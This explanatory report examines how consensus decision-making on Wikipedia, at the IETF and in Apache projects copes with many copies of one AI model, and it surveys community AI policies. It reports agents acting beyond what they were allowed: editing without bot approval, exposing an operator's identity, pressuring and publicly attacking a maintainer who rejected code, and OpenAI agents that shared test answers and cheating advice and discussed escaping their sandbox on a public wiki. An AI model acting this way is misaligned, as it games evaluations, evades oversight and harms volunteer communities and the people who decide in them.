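# Many copies of one AI model in community decisions made by consensus

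## How consensus processes decide, and what a copy of a model is

In consensus decision-making, a group settles a question by discussion, and someone judges whether the group has addressed the objections to a proposal rather than only counting votes. Many volunteer communities that maintain shared resources on the internet work this way. Wikipedia's editors use consensus to decide what an article will contain. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, use it to decide how a protocol will behave. Open-source software projects use versions of it to accept or reject changes to code.

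These communities let nearly anyone comment, and they developed on the assumption that each commenter is a separate person thinking independently. AI systems break that assumption because one person can run the same system many times at once and have each run post its own comments. Ten comments may now come from ten people, from one person running a program ten times, or from ten people who all asked the same program. How much such comments should count depends on what a community wants from a comment, and the procedures differ on this more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

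### A Wikipedia request for comment

Most agreement on Wikipedia needs no procedure, because under the site's consensus policy an edit is presumed to have consensus until another editor disputes or reverts it. If someone does, the editors involved discuss it on the article's talk page. If they can't agree, one of them can open a request for comment, which is a neutrally worded question on the talk page, with notices elsewhere on the site to attract uninvolved editors. By custom, each participant answers with a word or two in bold, usually "support" or "oppose", and then gives a reason.

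An uninvolved editor, the closer, then reads the whole discussion and writes a statement of its result. Wikipedia's essay *Advice on closing discussions*, written by experienced editors, describes how to do this but is not binding policy. The closer reports what the participants decided rather than deciding for them. Editors call it a "supervote" when a closer puts personal reasoning above the participants'. Closing still takes a good deal of judgement. Closers weigh each argument chiefly by its grounding in Wikipedia's policies and guidelines, and they disregard arguments that misread a policy or the question. Comments that only express agreement with an earlier editor, such as "per" followed by that editor's name, count for something, but only after the closer has considered the fuller comments. A panel, typically of three administrators, closes very contentious discussions.

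Numbers matter loosely. The essay gives 30 to 70 per cent support as a very rough range for a finding of "no consensus", and the strength of the arguments matters more as a discussion nears either edge of that range. Suppose twenty editors want to allow citations to a certain news site and ten do not. Support is 67 per cent, just inside the range, and five more supporting comments would raise it to 71 per cent, just outside. A good closer would not decide by these percentages, because an argument does not become valid or stronger when more people make it. But when a policy needs interpreting, closers use numbers to learn which interpretation most of the community holds, so the five extra comments could change the result.

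If the closer finds no consensus, the article usually stays as it was before the dispute, although editors often remove contentious claims about living people. Closers can also find, though they rarely do, that false accounts or selective recruitment have distorted the discussion too badly for them to evaluate consensus.

### An IETF working group

The IETF has no members. Anyone who joins a working group's mailing list can contribute, and people take part as individuals. *An Unofficial Guide to Participating in the IETF*, by the IETF AIPREF Working Group, explains that what engineers say on the list does not represent their employers, and that other participants frown on anyone who claims to speak for others. Because anyone can join, a vote would have no defined electorate. Instead, a more senior official called an area director appoints a chair, who looks for "rough consensus".

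*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) gives the fullest account of that standard. The IETF published it as RFC 7282 in its Requests for Comments series, which is unrelated to Wikipedia's procedure of nearly the same name. Resnick imagines a group that must choose between two data formats. The chair asks whether everyone is happy with format A, then asks the same about format B, hears objections to both, and concludes that the group has deadlocked. Instead of looking for agreement, the chair should ask whether anyone *cannot live with* format A, and why, because the answers separate the engineers who dislike a choice from those who think it will fail.

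The group then discusses the reasons for the objection. It may find the objection sound and change the design, or it may persuade the objector that the problem is a matter of taste. Sometimes everyone agrees that a shortcoming is real, but most of the group thinks it isn't worth fixing. The chair can then declare rough consensus even if the objector still objects, provided that the group has honestly considered the point. The IETF calls this *addressing* an objection without *accommodating* it.

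At a face-to-face meeting, the chair may ask each side to hum. The hum shows roughly where support lies and so which objections to take first, but Resnick insists that it should only start the discussion, never settle it. Final decisions belong on the mailing list, where people who missed the meeting can still object. An unanswered objection blocks rough consensus however many people favour the proposal, so Resnick concludes that recruiting supporters in bulk, or "vote stuffing", should not change the outcome.

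The IETF's formal rules are less consistent about numbers. In *Working Group Guidelines*, Bradner (1998) wrote that 51 per cent of a group is not rough consensus and that 99 per cent is better than rough, which sounds like a vote with a high threshold. Yet Bradner also warned chairs against judging by the volume of messages, since one or two people may write most of them. In *Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups*, a draft with no formal standing so far, Nottingham and Resnick (2026) propose dropping the percentages. The chair would instead check that the question lies within the group's authority, that the outcome has enough support, and that the group has addressed every objection. Only new information could then reopen a recorded decision, and the arrival of people who missed the discussion would not count.

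### An open-source project

Open-source projects vary widely in how they make decisions. The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts hundreds of them, has unusually explicit rules, which differ by kind of decision.

The lightest is lazy consensus. A developer announces that a patch fixes a certain bug and will go in unless somebody objects within three days, and silence then counts as consent. When a change to the code goes to a formal vote, it needs three votes of +1 and none of −1. A −1 from a qualified voter is a veto, and nobody can override it; it stands until the voter withdraws it. In exchange the voter must give a technical justification, for example that the change opens a security hole or slows the program down. A veto without one has no weight. (Voters can also use fractions to show strength of feeling: −0.9 tells the others that the voter really dislikes the idea but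 will not stand in the way.)

The Apache Software Foundation drops the veto for votes on releasing a finished version. At least three members of the project's management committee must vote in favour, and more members must vote in favour than against. Simple majorities settle procedural questions. Projects also hold formal votes when they add committers, the people who may change the code directly.

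All three processes count supporters at some point. Wikipedia's closers do so when support is near the edges of a rough range, IETF chairs do so when they ask whether a proposal has enough support, and Apache projects do so explicitly. Apache's threshold is the lowest, and three agreeing votes would be easy to manufacture if anyone's vote could bind the project. Apache guards against this by deciding beforehand whose votes are binding. Anyone may vote, but only committee members' votes are formally binding, and the Apache Software Foundation expects contributors to earn influence through sustained work. Wikipedia and the IETF let anyone take part and rely on the person who judges the discussion.

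Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy starts from the principle of one account per editor. A sockpuppet is an extra account that a person misuses, typically to appear to be several people. The policy's limits apply to each person, however many accounts that person holds. The policy also forbids shared accounts, with a few exceptions, and requires a clear link between an automated account, or bot, and its owner's account. All of these rules assume that there are people behind the accounts and that they can be counted.

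### Copies, agents and operators

A *model* is a trained AI system, such as one version of Claude or GPT. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the model uses to calculate probabilities for what comes next in a text. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use, and the company that serves it can load them on many machines and run thousands of sessions at once. Each session is a *copy*, or instance, with its own instructions and conversation record. A copy has no information about what other copies are doing unless someone passes it along or the copy reads what they have posted.

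An *agent* is a copy that takes actions, such as posting a comment or editing a page, with little or no human approval of each step. The *operator* is the person or organisation that starts the agent and gives it a task. The operator is usually a customer of the company that trained the model and has no say in what the weights contain.

Copies of one model share the same weights, so they have the same knowledge, errors and gaps from training, and they tend to be swayed by the same arguments. If training left the model with a mistaken version of a Wikipedia guideline, every copy that works from memory is liable to cite the guideline wrongly in the same way. Operators can still give each copy different instructions, documents and tools, such as a search engine or a machine on which to run code, and different copies may have different operators. Copies can also differ by chance, because the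 software usually picks each next word by a random draw from the model's probabilities.

Some of these differences matter more than others. Suppose a model, given certain instructions and documents, answers a question wrongly 80% of the time. An operator who runs a hundred copies this way will get about eighty wrong answers, which looks like a decisive majority for the wrong side. Running more copies would measure the model's tendency more precisely but would not help anyone find the right answer. Personas help little, because telling one copy to write as a retired teacher and another as a network engineer changes their prose more reliably than the knowledge behind it.

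Access to different documents and tools can make copies of a model differ in useful ways. A copy that has opened the newspaper archive may find a fact the others lack, and one that has run a patch on real hardware has a test result that people can check for themselves. Switching to another model changes the weights too, but companies train their models on much of the same public text, so two models may still fail on the same questions.

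### Four ways to get twenty comments

Suppose the twenty supporting comments in the request for comment about the news site come from twenty accounts, and each gives a reason. The comments could have been produced in very different ways, and the closer, who sees only account names and text, may not be able to tell which.

| Case | What happened | People behind the comments | Models | Who settled on "support" |
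|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, one model | An editor starts twenty agents on the same model and gives each an account | 1 | 1 | The editor, or the copies |
| One operator, several models | The editor spreads the twenty agents over four companies' models | 1 | 4 | The editor, or the copies |
| Many operators, one model | Twenty editors each run an agent of their own, and all chose the same model | 20 | 1 | Each editor, or each agent |
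| Assisted writers | Twenty editors post their own comments after the same model has helped to write them | 20 | 1 | Each editor |

Real discussions will mix these cases, and the two cases with twenty people are not sharply distinct. An editor who carefully reads an agent's draft before approving it is close to an assisted writer, and one who pastes in a model's answer unread has in effect left the judgement to the model.

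### Support as evidence and support as representation

A show of support does two jobs, and people who argue over whether numbers should matter often have different jobs in mind.

Agreement can provide evidence that a proposal is sound. If many people have looked at a plan and found no fault, it is less likely to have an obvious one. Wikipedia's page on the wisdom of the crowd, an essay by editors, goes further and claims that stronger arguments persuade more people, so in a large enough discussion the count of bolded choices shows which side argued better. Under Apache's rules, where a project requires review before a change goes in, a +1 strongly implies that the voter has tested the patch and found it good, so three such votes imply three tests.

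The other purpose of support is representation, which means showing that the people affected by a decision accept it. Some standards bodies base their whole idea of consensus on this. Nottingham and Resnick quote the definition used by the international bodies ISO and IEC, under which consensus requires the absence of sustained opposition "from any important part of the concerned interests". Anyone applying that test has to ask whom each objector speaks for. The IETF takes nearly the opposite approach. Nottingham and Resnick state that the IETF's is "not a representative process" and rest its legitimacy on expertise and on the success of its standards. They also deny that support establishes that an outcome is correct, but they keep it as a threshold so that a proposal cannot pass merely because few people were paying attention. Even that threshold requires support from real people, since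 a hundred agents posting approval would not show that any engineer cared.

On Wikipedia, gauging what the community thinks and judging who has the better argument overlap more. The community writes its own guidelines, so what a guideline means depends partly on how most editors interpret it. A closer who counts those interpretations therefore learns about both the community's view and the strength of each side's argument.

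Agreement among reviewers is weaker evidence when their judgments are correlated, meaning that they tend to be right and wrong together. Twenty agreeing reviewers are persuasive when each had a separate chance to notice a flaw. Suppose a news site under review invented several interviews, and the scandal broke after the model's training ended. Copies that rely on memory will all miss it, whether one person runs them or twenty people do. People's judgments are correlated too, since engineers from one company tend to share its habits and editors who read the same newspaper share its omissions. But copies of a model are more strongly correlated and cheaper to use, so a stranger to the community can now bring in twenty near-identical reviewers in an afternoon, which was not possible before.

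Comments can represent many people even when those people's views are highly correlated. If everyone in a town follows the same newspaper's voting advice, their votes are still counted separately. For comments to represent separate people, each must express the view of a different person. When one operator runs all twenty agents, the comments show only that one person accepts the proposal. Spreading the agents over four models may recover some of the evidence lost by using copies of one model, since one model may catch what another misses, but it doesn't increase the number of people who agree.

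When twenty operators run copies of the same model, whether a copy's comment expresses its operator's view depends on what that operator asked for. An editor who tells an agent to support the news site, and explains why, has expressed a view through it, as they might through a secretary. Another editor may have told an agent to join whatever discussions were open that week and may never have seen the question. That agent's "support" is at best a guess at what its operator would want.

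Assisted writers show most clearly how agreement can express acceptance of a decision without adding much evidence that it is right. If twenty editors each made up their own mind that a site is reliable and then asked a model for better phrasing, their agreement still counts fully as both acceptance and evidence, even if their comments read alike. If they asked the model what to think first and agreed with its answer, their acceptance is still genuine, but their agreement adds little evidence that the site is reliable. A closer who knew this could record twenty editors in favour and still weigh their shared reason once.

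## What AI agents have done in volunteer communities, and the rules adopted since

In 2026, AI agents edited Wikipedia, posted thousands of messages on a smaller wiki and sent code to an open-source project, often without the approval those communities expect. The best-known cases involve either one agent acting alone or a large group of agents that took no part in any decision. None shows copies of one model changing the result of a consensus discussion.

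Several communities wrote rules about AI over the same months. Most of these rules apply to one contribution at a time. They cover whether a person wrote it, whether that person disclosed using a model, and who is responsible for it. Twenty people could all consult the same model before writing their own comments and still follow nearly every rule.

### Single agents on Wikipedia and elsewhere

An account called TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026. *TomWikiAssist*, an article about the case in the newsletter The Wikipedian, reports that it edited articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several new ones, at least one of them good enough to pass a casual review. Volunteers who check new pages still recognised the writing as machine-made and flagged it on 6 March. The account soon replied that it was an agent built on Claude, Anthropic's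 model, and that it ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a model act without a person approving each step. It also added a notice to its user page. One editor halted it with a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and another blocked the account.

A blocked account can usually still write on its own talk page, and within a week the editor who had blocked the agent asked it there what it had been for. The agent answered at length and gave, unasked, the full name of its alleged operator, which may have breached Wikipedia's rule against revealing who editors are. An editor tried the string of characters again, this time without effect. The agent then posted a complaint about that editor's conduct, citing Wikipedia's policies on civility, harassment and personal attacks. The block prevented it from posting on the noticeboard for such complaints, so it asked "any uninvolved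 editor" to consider filing one there. Administrators then blocked it from the talk page too.

If anyone had taken up that request, a person would have been speaking for an agent, and it is unclear whom the agent was speaking for. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). The agent published a blog post complaining about its treatment, and Gizmodo reported that Jacobs admitted he "might have suggested" writing about the experience. An editor reading the post could not have known whether Jacobs agreed with it, had asked for it, or had never seen it.

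On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, to the administrators. Its edits to a range of articles looked machine-written, it had connected through home internet addresses that hid its origin, and it had ignored warnings. The account stopped editing without explanation, and Wikipedia blocked it. The Wikipedian does not identify an operator, so the claim that the account was an agent rests on the editors' suspicion.

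Editors had been discussing how to prepare for agents since mid-February, in a thread with more than 140 comments from over 36 participants. Some thought the rule against bot-like editing already covered agents. Others answered that older bots caused trouble through speed and volume, whereas an agent can edit as slowly as a person, and TomWikiAssist had done so. One participant doubted that it mattered whether an account was an agent or a person pretending to be one, since editors would have to deal with both the same way.

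Another OpenClaw agent offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used library for the Python programming language, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer developer, rejected it. The agent then published an article defending its code and attacking Shambaugh, and later posted an apology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*. An agent can put this kind of pressure on a decision-maker without having a vote. Wikipedia, the IETF and Apache all give a good deal of power to individuals, such as a closer, a chair or a committee member with a veto, and repeated public attacks could wear those people down.

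### OpenAI's agents on DseWiki and Wikimedia's sites

The largest incident took place on DseWiki, a mostly dormant German-language wiki about programming that anyone can edit. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that thousands of agents had used it as a message board (Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective had traced more than 15,000 edits to AI agents, and that OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters published its story. The agents were taking tests set by OpenAI and used the wiki to share answers and advice on cheating. OpenAI described the episode as misalignment, meaning its systems had failed to follow human intentions.

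*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the agents posted under 3,700 distinct names they chose themselves. Nolan reported that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. One was "OpenAIResearcher", which identifies the right company but sounds like a person who works there. The number of names does not show how many copies were posting, since one agent can use several names and several agents can share one.

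By comparison, just over forty editors took part in the discussion in which English Wikipedia banned machine-written articles. The agents on DseWiki used almost ninety times as many names, and a single company was behind them. Anyone who wants many names can evidently get them, but names alone would not decide a Wikipedia discussion, because the editors who close discussions weigh arguments and a flood of new accounts attracts suspicion.

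DseWiki also shows that copies can start working together without their operator arranging it. These agents could read what others had posted and add to it. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, the agents tried to carry on. A group of agents may therefore be coordinated even when a closer correctly finds that nobody recruited them.

OpenAI admitted that its agents had written to "several internet sites", NDTV reported. One was a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, which agents edited almost 30 times from May to July, according to Fortune (2026). A site that small may have no one to notice the edits.

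The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites for similar activity. On 5 October it reported edits by agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Almost all the edits were tests in "sandboxes", practice pages that general readers don't see. A few changed the configuration of a citation tool, and the foundation thinks these may have been malicious. Nobody had sought the approval that Wikipedia requires for bots. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation's statement at length.

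Some agents had also left notes about their tasks on a note-taking tool that the foundation hosts. The foundation concluded that this had not led to coordination, and it found no evidence that agents had used its systems to coordinate. It still warned that agents might "make misleading edits at scale", which volunteers and security staff would then have to find and undo (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*).

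### Effects on consensus decisions

None of these incidents shows copies of a model changing the outcome of a consensus decision. TomWikiAssist and HermeneuticMind each appear to have been a single agent. The agents on DseWiki were sharing test answers on a wiki where almost no one was making decisions, and most of the edits the Wikimedia Foundation found were on practice pages. For now, the worry that copies could decide a discussion is based on what agents can do.

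The lack of a case among these incidents is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Volunteers suspected TomWikiAssist because of its prose, and the agent then confirmed their suspicion. Agents that wrote short, plain comments and disclosed nothing would be harder to spot, and a closer who missed them would have no incident to report. The foundation complained of the "difficulty and effort" it had taken to investigate and attribute agents' activity.

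Some people also have a motive to manipulate Wikipedia. An article in Wikipedia's own newspaper, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026), quotes a *New York Times* report on people whom Jeffrey Epstein hired to improve his reputation after he left jail in 2009. They built networks of fake Wikipedia accounts to get changes past administrators. Epstein paid people for this work, which agents could do for much less money.

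### Who may speak

English Wikipedia's strictest rule on AI applies to articles, not discussions. On 24 November 2025, its editors adopted a guideline against using large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison 2025). On 20 March 2026, the date given in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, they accepted a ban on using LLMs to generate or rewrite any article content. Editors may still use an LLM to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. Under Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, they may also accept an LLM's suggestions for their own prose, provided that the LLM "doesn't introduce content of its own".

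Information Age and Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* give the vote as 40 to 2, while *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. At 40 to 2, support was 95 per cent, so a few more comments on either side would not have changed the result. Beutler Ink says the agent TomWikiAssist was not the reason for the ban, but Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed it, did have agents in mind and told Adair that one "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

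Wikipedia's information page on large language models, which is neither a policy nor a guideline, gives separate advice for discussions. It advises editors not to have a model generate their comments, because comments that "do not represent an actual person's thoughts" are not useful in discussions. Other editors may strike out or collapse a comment that a model obviously generated, and someone who keeps posting such comments risks being blocked. Editors may still use a model to check their grammar or translate words they don't know.

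The reason for this advice concerns whose view a comment expresses, but editors can usually act only on how it reads. Someone who thinks hard about a question and then lets a model phrase the answer may see their comment struck out, while an agent with a plain style gets through. The reason is also too broad. Suppose an agent checks a quotation in an article against the cited book and finds that it is wrong. The agent's comment may represent nobody's thoughts, but any editor can check it against the book.

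Rust, an open-source programming language, has stricter rules for discussion. In *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, Nelson (2026) announced on 5 August that five teams had adopted a policy for the main repository, which holds the compiler and the standard library. Contributors may use models privately, but they may not post comments that an LLM created or replace human judgement with an LLM's. In its guidance to contributors, *Writing LLM-created code*, the Rust Project writes, "We want to hear from you, not from your agent." The rules for code are looser, since contributors can submit some LLM-created code under experimental rules, and review bots may take part with disclosure.

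The ban on replacing human judgement would cover an engineer who asks a model what to think about a proposal and then types out the answer by hand. Wikipedia's remedy would miss that person because it depends on a comment looking machine-made. Reviewers at Rust would probably miss them too, because the comment doesn't show how its author reached the view. The ban depends on contributors' honesty, and the Rust Project treats lying as a breach of its code of conduct.

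*LLVM AI tool policy*, a proposal for the LLVM compiler tools project, would bar agents from acting in the project's spaces without a person's approval. It would also bar review tools that publish comments no one has read. A contributor could still have a model write documentation, then check and edit it before posting.

Bitcoin's developers have argued over whether to have rules on AI at all. In *Add AI policy*, jonatack (2026) opened a draft policy for discussion in August. It called for each Bitcoin Improvement Proposal, a document proposing a change to Bitcoin, to have a human author who fully understands it. jonatack added that the project did not, for now, want changes "opened or driven by autonomous agents". Another contributor, kanzure, saw no value in a policy and advised reviewers to simply reject bad work. In October jonatack sympathized with this view, said that AI use and quality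 were changing fast, and closed the draft.

Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, is a separate project and has an AI policy. Its developers were debating one in May 2026 in *doc: add an AI contribution policy* (2026), where project member willcl-ark expected any such text to be a "living document".

On Libera.Chat, a chat network popular with open-source projects, bots may join a channel only with permission from the people who run it. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that people kept deploying agents anyway, and that some had written in to explain why they thought the rules didn't cover their software. Attendees reaffirmed a ban on agent software that could "wander". They declined to name particular programs in the policy because they believed agents and their operators tend to read a list of examples as complete and conclude that unlisted software is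 exempt.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, gives milder advice in *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026). Its Advisory Board treats using a model as "a matter of personal choice" and sees benefits in using one for editing, asking questions about standards and building quick demonstrations. It also warns that if people automate their arguments, the group may get more text that is "less intentional and less meaningful", which other participants will have to read.

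As of August 2026, the IETF had no shared norms on using LLMs in its discussions. Farrell and Feng urged it to develop some in *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (2026). Their draft grew out of a mailing-list argument in which one of them had used AI to express ideas in English, and the other had recognised the style and stopped engaging. Farrell argues that readers of largely machine-written messages cannot be confident that they are really talking to the sender, so they may as well treat the messages as spam.

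Letting a group ignore machine-written messages fits badly with rough consensus, in which an unanswered objection blocks agreement no matter who raised it. If one of those messages correctly points out that a protocol will fail under load, and the chair lets the group ignore it, a sound objection goes unanswered. Farrell's complaint about wasted time and lost trust is fair, but a chair would still need someone to check whether such messages contain a new technical point.

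These texts have very different standing:

| Text | What it covers | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia's guideline | Article text | In force since March 2026 |
| English Wikipedia's information page | Comments and other uses | Advice only |
| Rust's policy | The main repository | In force; not an official stance of the whole project |
| Bitcoin Core's policy | Contributions to that software | In place by July 2026 |
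| Draft for Bitcoin Improvement Proposals | Proposals and comments on them | Its author closed it on 18 October 2026 |
| W3C's note | Standards work | The Advisory Board endorses it; W3C and its members do not |
| Farrell and Feng's draft | IETF discussions | No formal standing; expires on 7 February 2027 |
| Libera.Chat's rules on bots | The whole network | In force; staff plan to revisit them in January 2027 |

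Rust may add to its rules. *Project-wide LLM policy* (clarfonthey, 2026) proposed an LLM policy for the entire project on 4 May, and discussion was still open in June. Unusually, it asked commenters to suggest specific changes to the text rather than simply state their view of LLMs, even with reasons. Whatever its purpose, this request makes bare support less useful, because twenty comments that only expressed support would not suggest any changes.

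### What contributors must disclose

Wikipedia's information page advises editors who use an LLM to generate or modify text to mention the LLM in the edit summary, the short note attached to each edit. Rust requires contributors to disclose the LLM uses it allows conditionally. They must write the disclosure themselves, though they may ask a model to review it privately. The LLVM proposal suggests adding a line beginning "Assisted-by" to the record of a change. On Libera.Chat, the July meeting favoured a tag to mark messages from LLM-driven bots, but put off the decision until the network reviews its LLM policy.

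Bitcoin Core's developers have also discussed how to credit agents. In July, sedited (2026) argued in *doc: Discourage adding AI agents as commit (co)-authors* that only those capable of fully understanding a change should be listed as its authors. This is compatible with LLVM's approach, because a project can ask contributors to name a tool without crediting it as an author.

A closer faced with twenty similar comments needs to know which model each person used and whether it supplied the opinion or only the wording. A statement that merely says AI was involved does little to help. One comment on the draft for Bitcoin Improvement Proposals came close to providing this information. The commenter, Hero-Gamer, explained having used ChatGPT, Meta's AI and Gemini to research the question and challenge one another's findings, then having reviewed and edited the results. Readers could tell that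 the suggestions came from one person who had consulted three models, and could weigh them accordingly.

Disclosures may not stay this detailed once everybody uses these tools. Farrell and Feng record a warning from the IETF's discussion that compulsory declarations could become like cookie banners on websites, so common that they stop being useful. A disclosure rule also affects only people who know about it and choose to comply, and HermeneuticMind's operator, if it had one, disclosed nothing.

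### Who is responsible for the text

The communities largely agree that whoever submits a text is responsible for it. W3C's Advisory Board says this in general terms, and a participant in the IETF discussion held senders "100% responsible" for what they send. For Bitcoin Core, sedited says the AI policy aims to make sure contributors take responsibility for understanding their changes. This requires more than accepting blame afterwards, because contributors can't approve an agent's work without reading it.

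Feng, who is not a native English speaker, describes in the IETF draft what taking responsibility can involve. An AI assistant scans the mailing lists for relevant threads. Feng reads the original messages and decides on a position, sometimes asking the assistant for the strongest counter-argument. The assistant drafts an English message only after Feng has decided, and Feng checks that it says what was meant, often over several rounds. The assistant never sends mail by itself. Feng does not consider it legitimate to ask a model what position to take and then sign the answer.

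Even with this careful method, Feng finds that the drafts tend to hedge between positions and commit to less than the author believes. An IETF chair judging consensus needs to know whether an objector *cannot live with* a proposal or merely dislikes it. If a model softens the wording and its user misses the change, the chair may record a serious objection as a matter of taste, and the same could happen to everyone who uses that model.

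It is hard to find the person responsible for an autonomous agent. TomWikiAssist's user page included the statement "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing", but editors could not hold software to that. They needed to reach the operator, and at first the only name they had came from the agent itself. Wikipedia's rule against exposing editors' identities made it awkward even to ask who the operator was.

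Naming a responsible person also doesn't limit how much that person posts. An operator could openly accept responsibility for twenty agents' comments, and a closer would still have to decide whether to count them as twenty separate opinions.

### Whether the rules address several copies

Farrell and Feng's draft raises the question but does not pursue it. Farrell writes that the problems with machine-written messages "are not the same as the sock-puppet problem, or a sybil attack", in which one party creates many false identities. Farrell adds that the problems remain even when a known and genuine participant sends the messages. The distinction is useful, but it does not settle what a chair should do when both problems occur together, or when many genuine participants send messages shaped by the same model. Elsewhere the draft records a concern that people might deliberately use LLM output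 to distort a discussion, but it does not propose a way to weigh it.

Wikipedia's information page doesn't cover several accounts that run the same model. If one editor runs them all, the older sockpuppetry policy applies, because its limits apply to the person. If twenty editors each run an agent, other editors can strike out the comments that look generated, one by one. If twenty editors ask the same model for its opinion and write their comments themselves, there may be no generated comments to strike out and no sockpuppetry.

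Rust limits the share of merged code changes that AI can write. It's FOSS's *AI Can No Longer Rampage Through Rust's Code Repo* describes a circuit breaker that pauses the merging of AI-authored changes once they exceed half of all merges in a six-week period, even if no one has found fault with a particular change. The rule would treat changes from ten different models the same as changes from one, and it doesn't affect how reviewers count support in a discussion.

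In *doc: add LLM section to CONTRIBUTING.md*, a proposal to Bitcoin Core in May, thomasbuilds (2026) argued that a few corporations build and control the leading models, so if enough contributors rely on them, those corporations could gain influence over which changes Bitcoin accepts and where the project goes. This could happen even if every contributor acts in good faith. For example, if a model tends to favour one way of storing data, fifty developers who ask for its advice may lean the same way, each believing that the other forty-nine reached the same conclusion independently.

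This argument about Bitcoin is still conjecture, because thomasbuilds offered it as a new thought and not as a report of something that had happened, but it describes a risk that responsibility rules don't address. A developer can understand a change completely, take full responsibility for it and still have got the preference for it from the same source as everyone else. The advice to "just reject bad or low quality work" doesn't help either, since each of the fifty contributions may be good on its own.

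## When one operator runs several accounts

Since at least 2005, Wikipedia's editors have dealt with people who secretly run several accounts, and the rules they wrote apply to the person behind the accounts. It makes no difference whether that person types each comment or starts a program that writes them, so the rules already cover an editor who gives twenty agents an account each.

### What Wikipedia's policy forbids and allows

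The basic principle of Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy, as worded in May 2024, is that policies apply "per person, not per account". The policy's example is the three-revert rule, which bars an editor from undoing other people's changes to a page more than three times in 24 hours. Someone with two accounts still gets only three reverts in total.

Sanctions also follow the person. In 2009 an administrator called Law turned out to be The_undertow, who had created the Law account while banned, as Lokshin reported in *Law affair*. GlassCobra, the administrator who had knowingly nominated him, wanted editors to judge him "solely by his actions and edits as Law". That is a fair way to judge the quality of someone's work, and an operator could make the same plea for an agent. The plea didn't help Law, who gave up his administrator's powers. The Arbitration Committee, a panel that handles Wikipedia's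 hardest conduct disputes, restricted him to his original account.

In discussions, the policy also forbids using extra accounts to "give the impression of more support for a position than actually exists", or using several accounts "in a way that suggests they are multiple people". The second rule isn't limited to false support, so it also covers accounts that disagree with each other. The policy separately forbids using one account to comment as if neutral in a discussion about another of one's accounts. If an operator's agent were in trouble with administrators, the operator could not send a second agent to defend it as an uninvolved editor.

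This part of the policy has changed little. *Sock puppetry* (2018), a printout of the policy filed in a US court case, contains the per-person clause and the ban on exaggerating support in the same words.

Editors may have more than one account if they have a good reason, such as using public computers or testing scripts. The policy asks them to link the accounts, ideally through similar names, notices on both user pages and a link in the signature. Clearly linked accounts may edit the same page. An editor may also keep a second account private, for instance to write about a topic their family finds controversial, but must not use both accounts on the same topics.

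Wikipedia's bot policy treats a bot as an alternative account of its operator, who must be easy to identify from the bot's user page and is responsible for whatever it posts. A bot needs approval for each task, and an unsupervised bot generally may not make changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling. Operators also aren't supposed to have the bot answer messages about itself. Under these rules, an agent would be unlikely to get approval to argue in a request for comment.

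Shared accounts, which Wikipedia calls role accounts, make several people look like one instead of adding people who don't exist. The policy forbids them because an account stands for one individual's edits, with a few exceptions, such as approved bots with several managers.

These clauses suggest a rule of "one operator, one voice" for agents. However many accounts an operator runs, a closer counts them together as at most one supporter or one objector. The policy doesn't quite go this far. Most of what it forbids in discussions is deception, which leaves open how to count ten accounts that deceive nobody. The rule extends the policy's per-person principle from reverts and bans to support. An operator may still offer any number of arguments, and the closer reads them all.

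### The Runcorn case

Runcorn was an administrator on English Wikipedia, one of the editors the community trusts to block accounts and delete pages. In May 2007 investigators established that the same person ran at least nine other accounts. *Sockpuppeting administrator desysopped, banned*, an article in Wikipedia's newspaper, The Signpost, reported the case.

Several of the accounts had been under suspicion since December 2005, when editors investigated a group of accounts around one called RachelBrown. Wikipedia later unblocked some of that group, and they went on editing. Somebody also brought up Runcorn privately on the Arbitration Committee's mailing list, but the evidence was inconclusive then.

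Dmcdevit, a former member of the committee, had no part in that exchange but had access to CheckUser, a tool that shows which internet addresses an account has used. While looking into a report about an account called Newport, Dmcdevit connected another account, Simul8, to an address that someone had used to vote twice. "It kept getting deeper and deeper," Dmcdevit said. Other editors with CheckUser access joined the investigation. The accounts had similar interests, backed each other up in disputes over article text and voted in the same debates, which fitted the technical evidence. At least three had written articles about British scientists and professors that read like résumés and took their text from *Who's Who*.

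The double voting may have changed at least one decision. An editor called Jreferee applied to become an administrator and received 69 per cent support, which was outside the range in which the officials who close such votes normally use their discretion. Runcorn and the other accounts cast six of the opposing votes. Without them, support would have been 75 per cent and Jreferee might have succeeded.

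The two percentages fit a vote of roughly 52 to 23. If the officials had known about the accounts and counted their operator as one opponent, the vote would have been about 52 to 18, or 74 per cent support, so the five extra votes account for nearly all of the difference.

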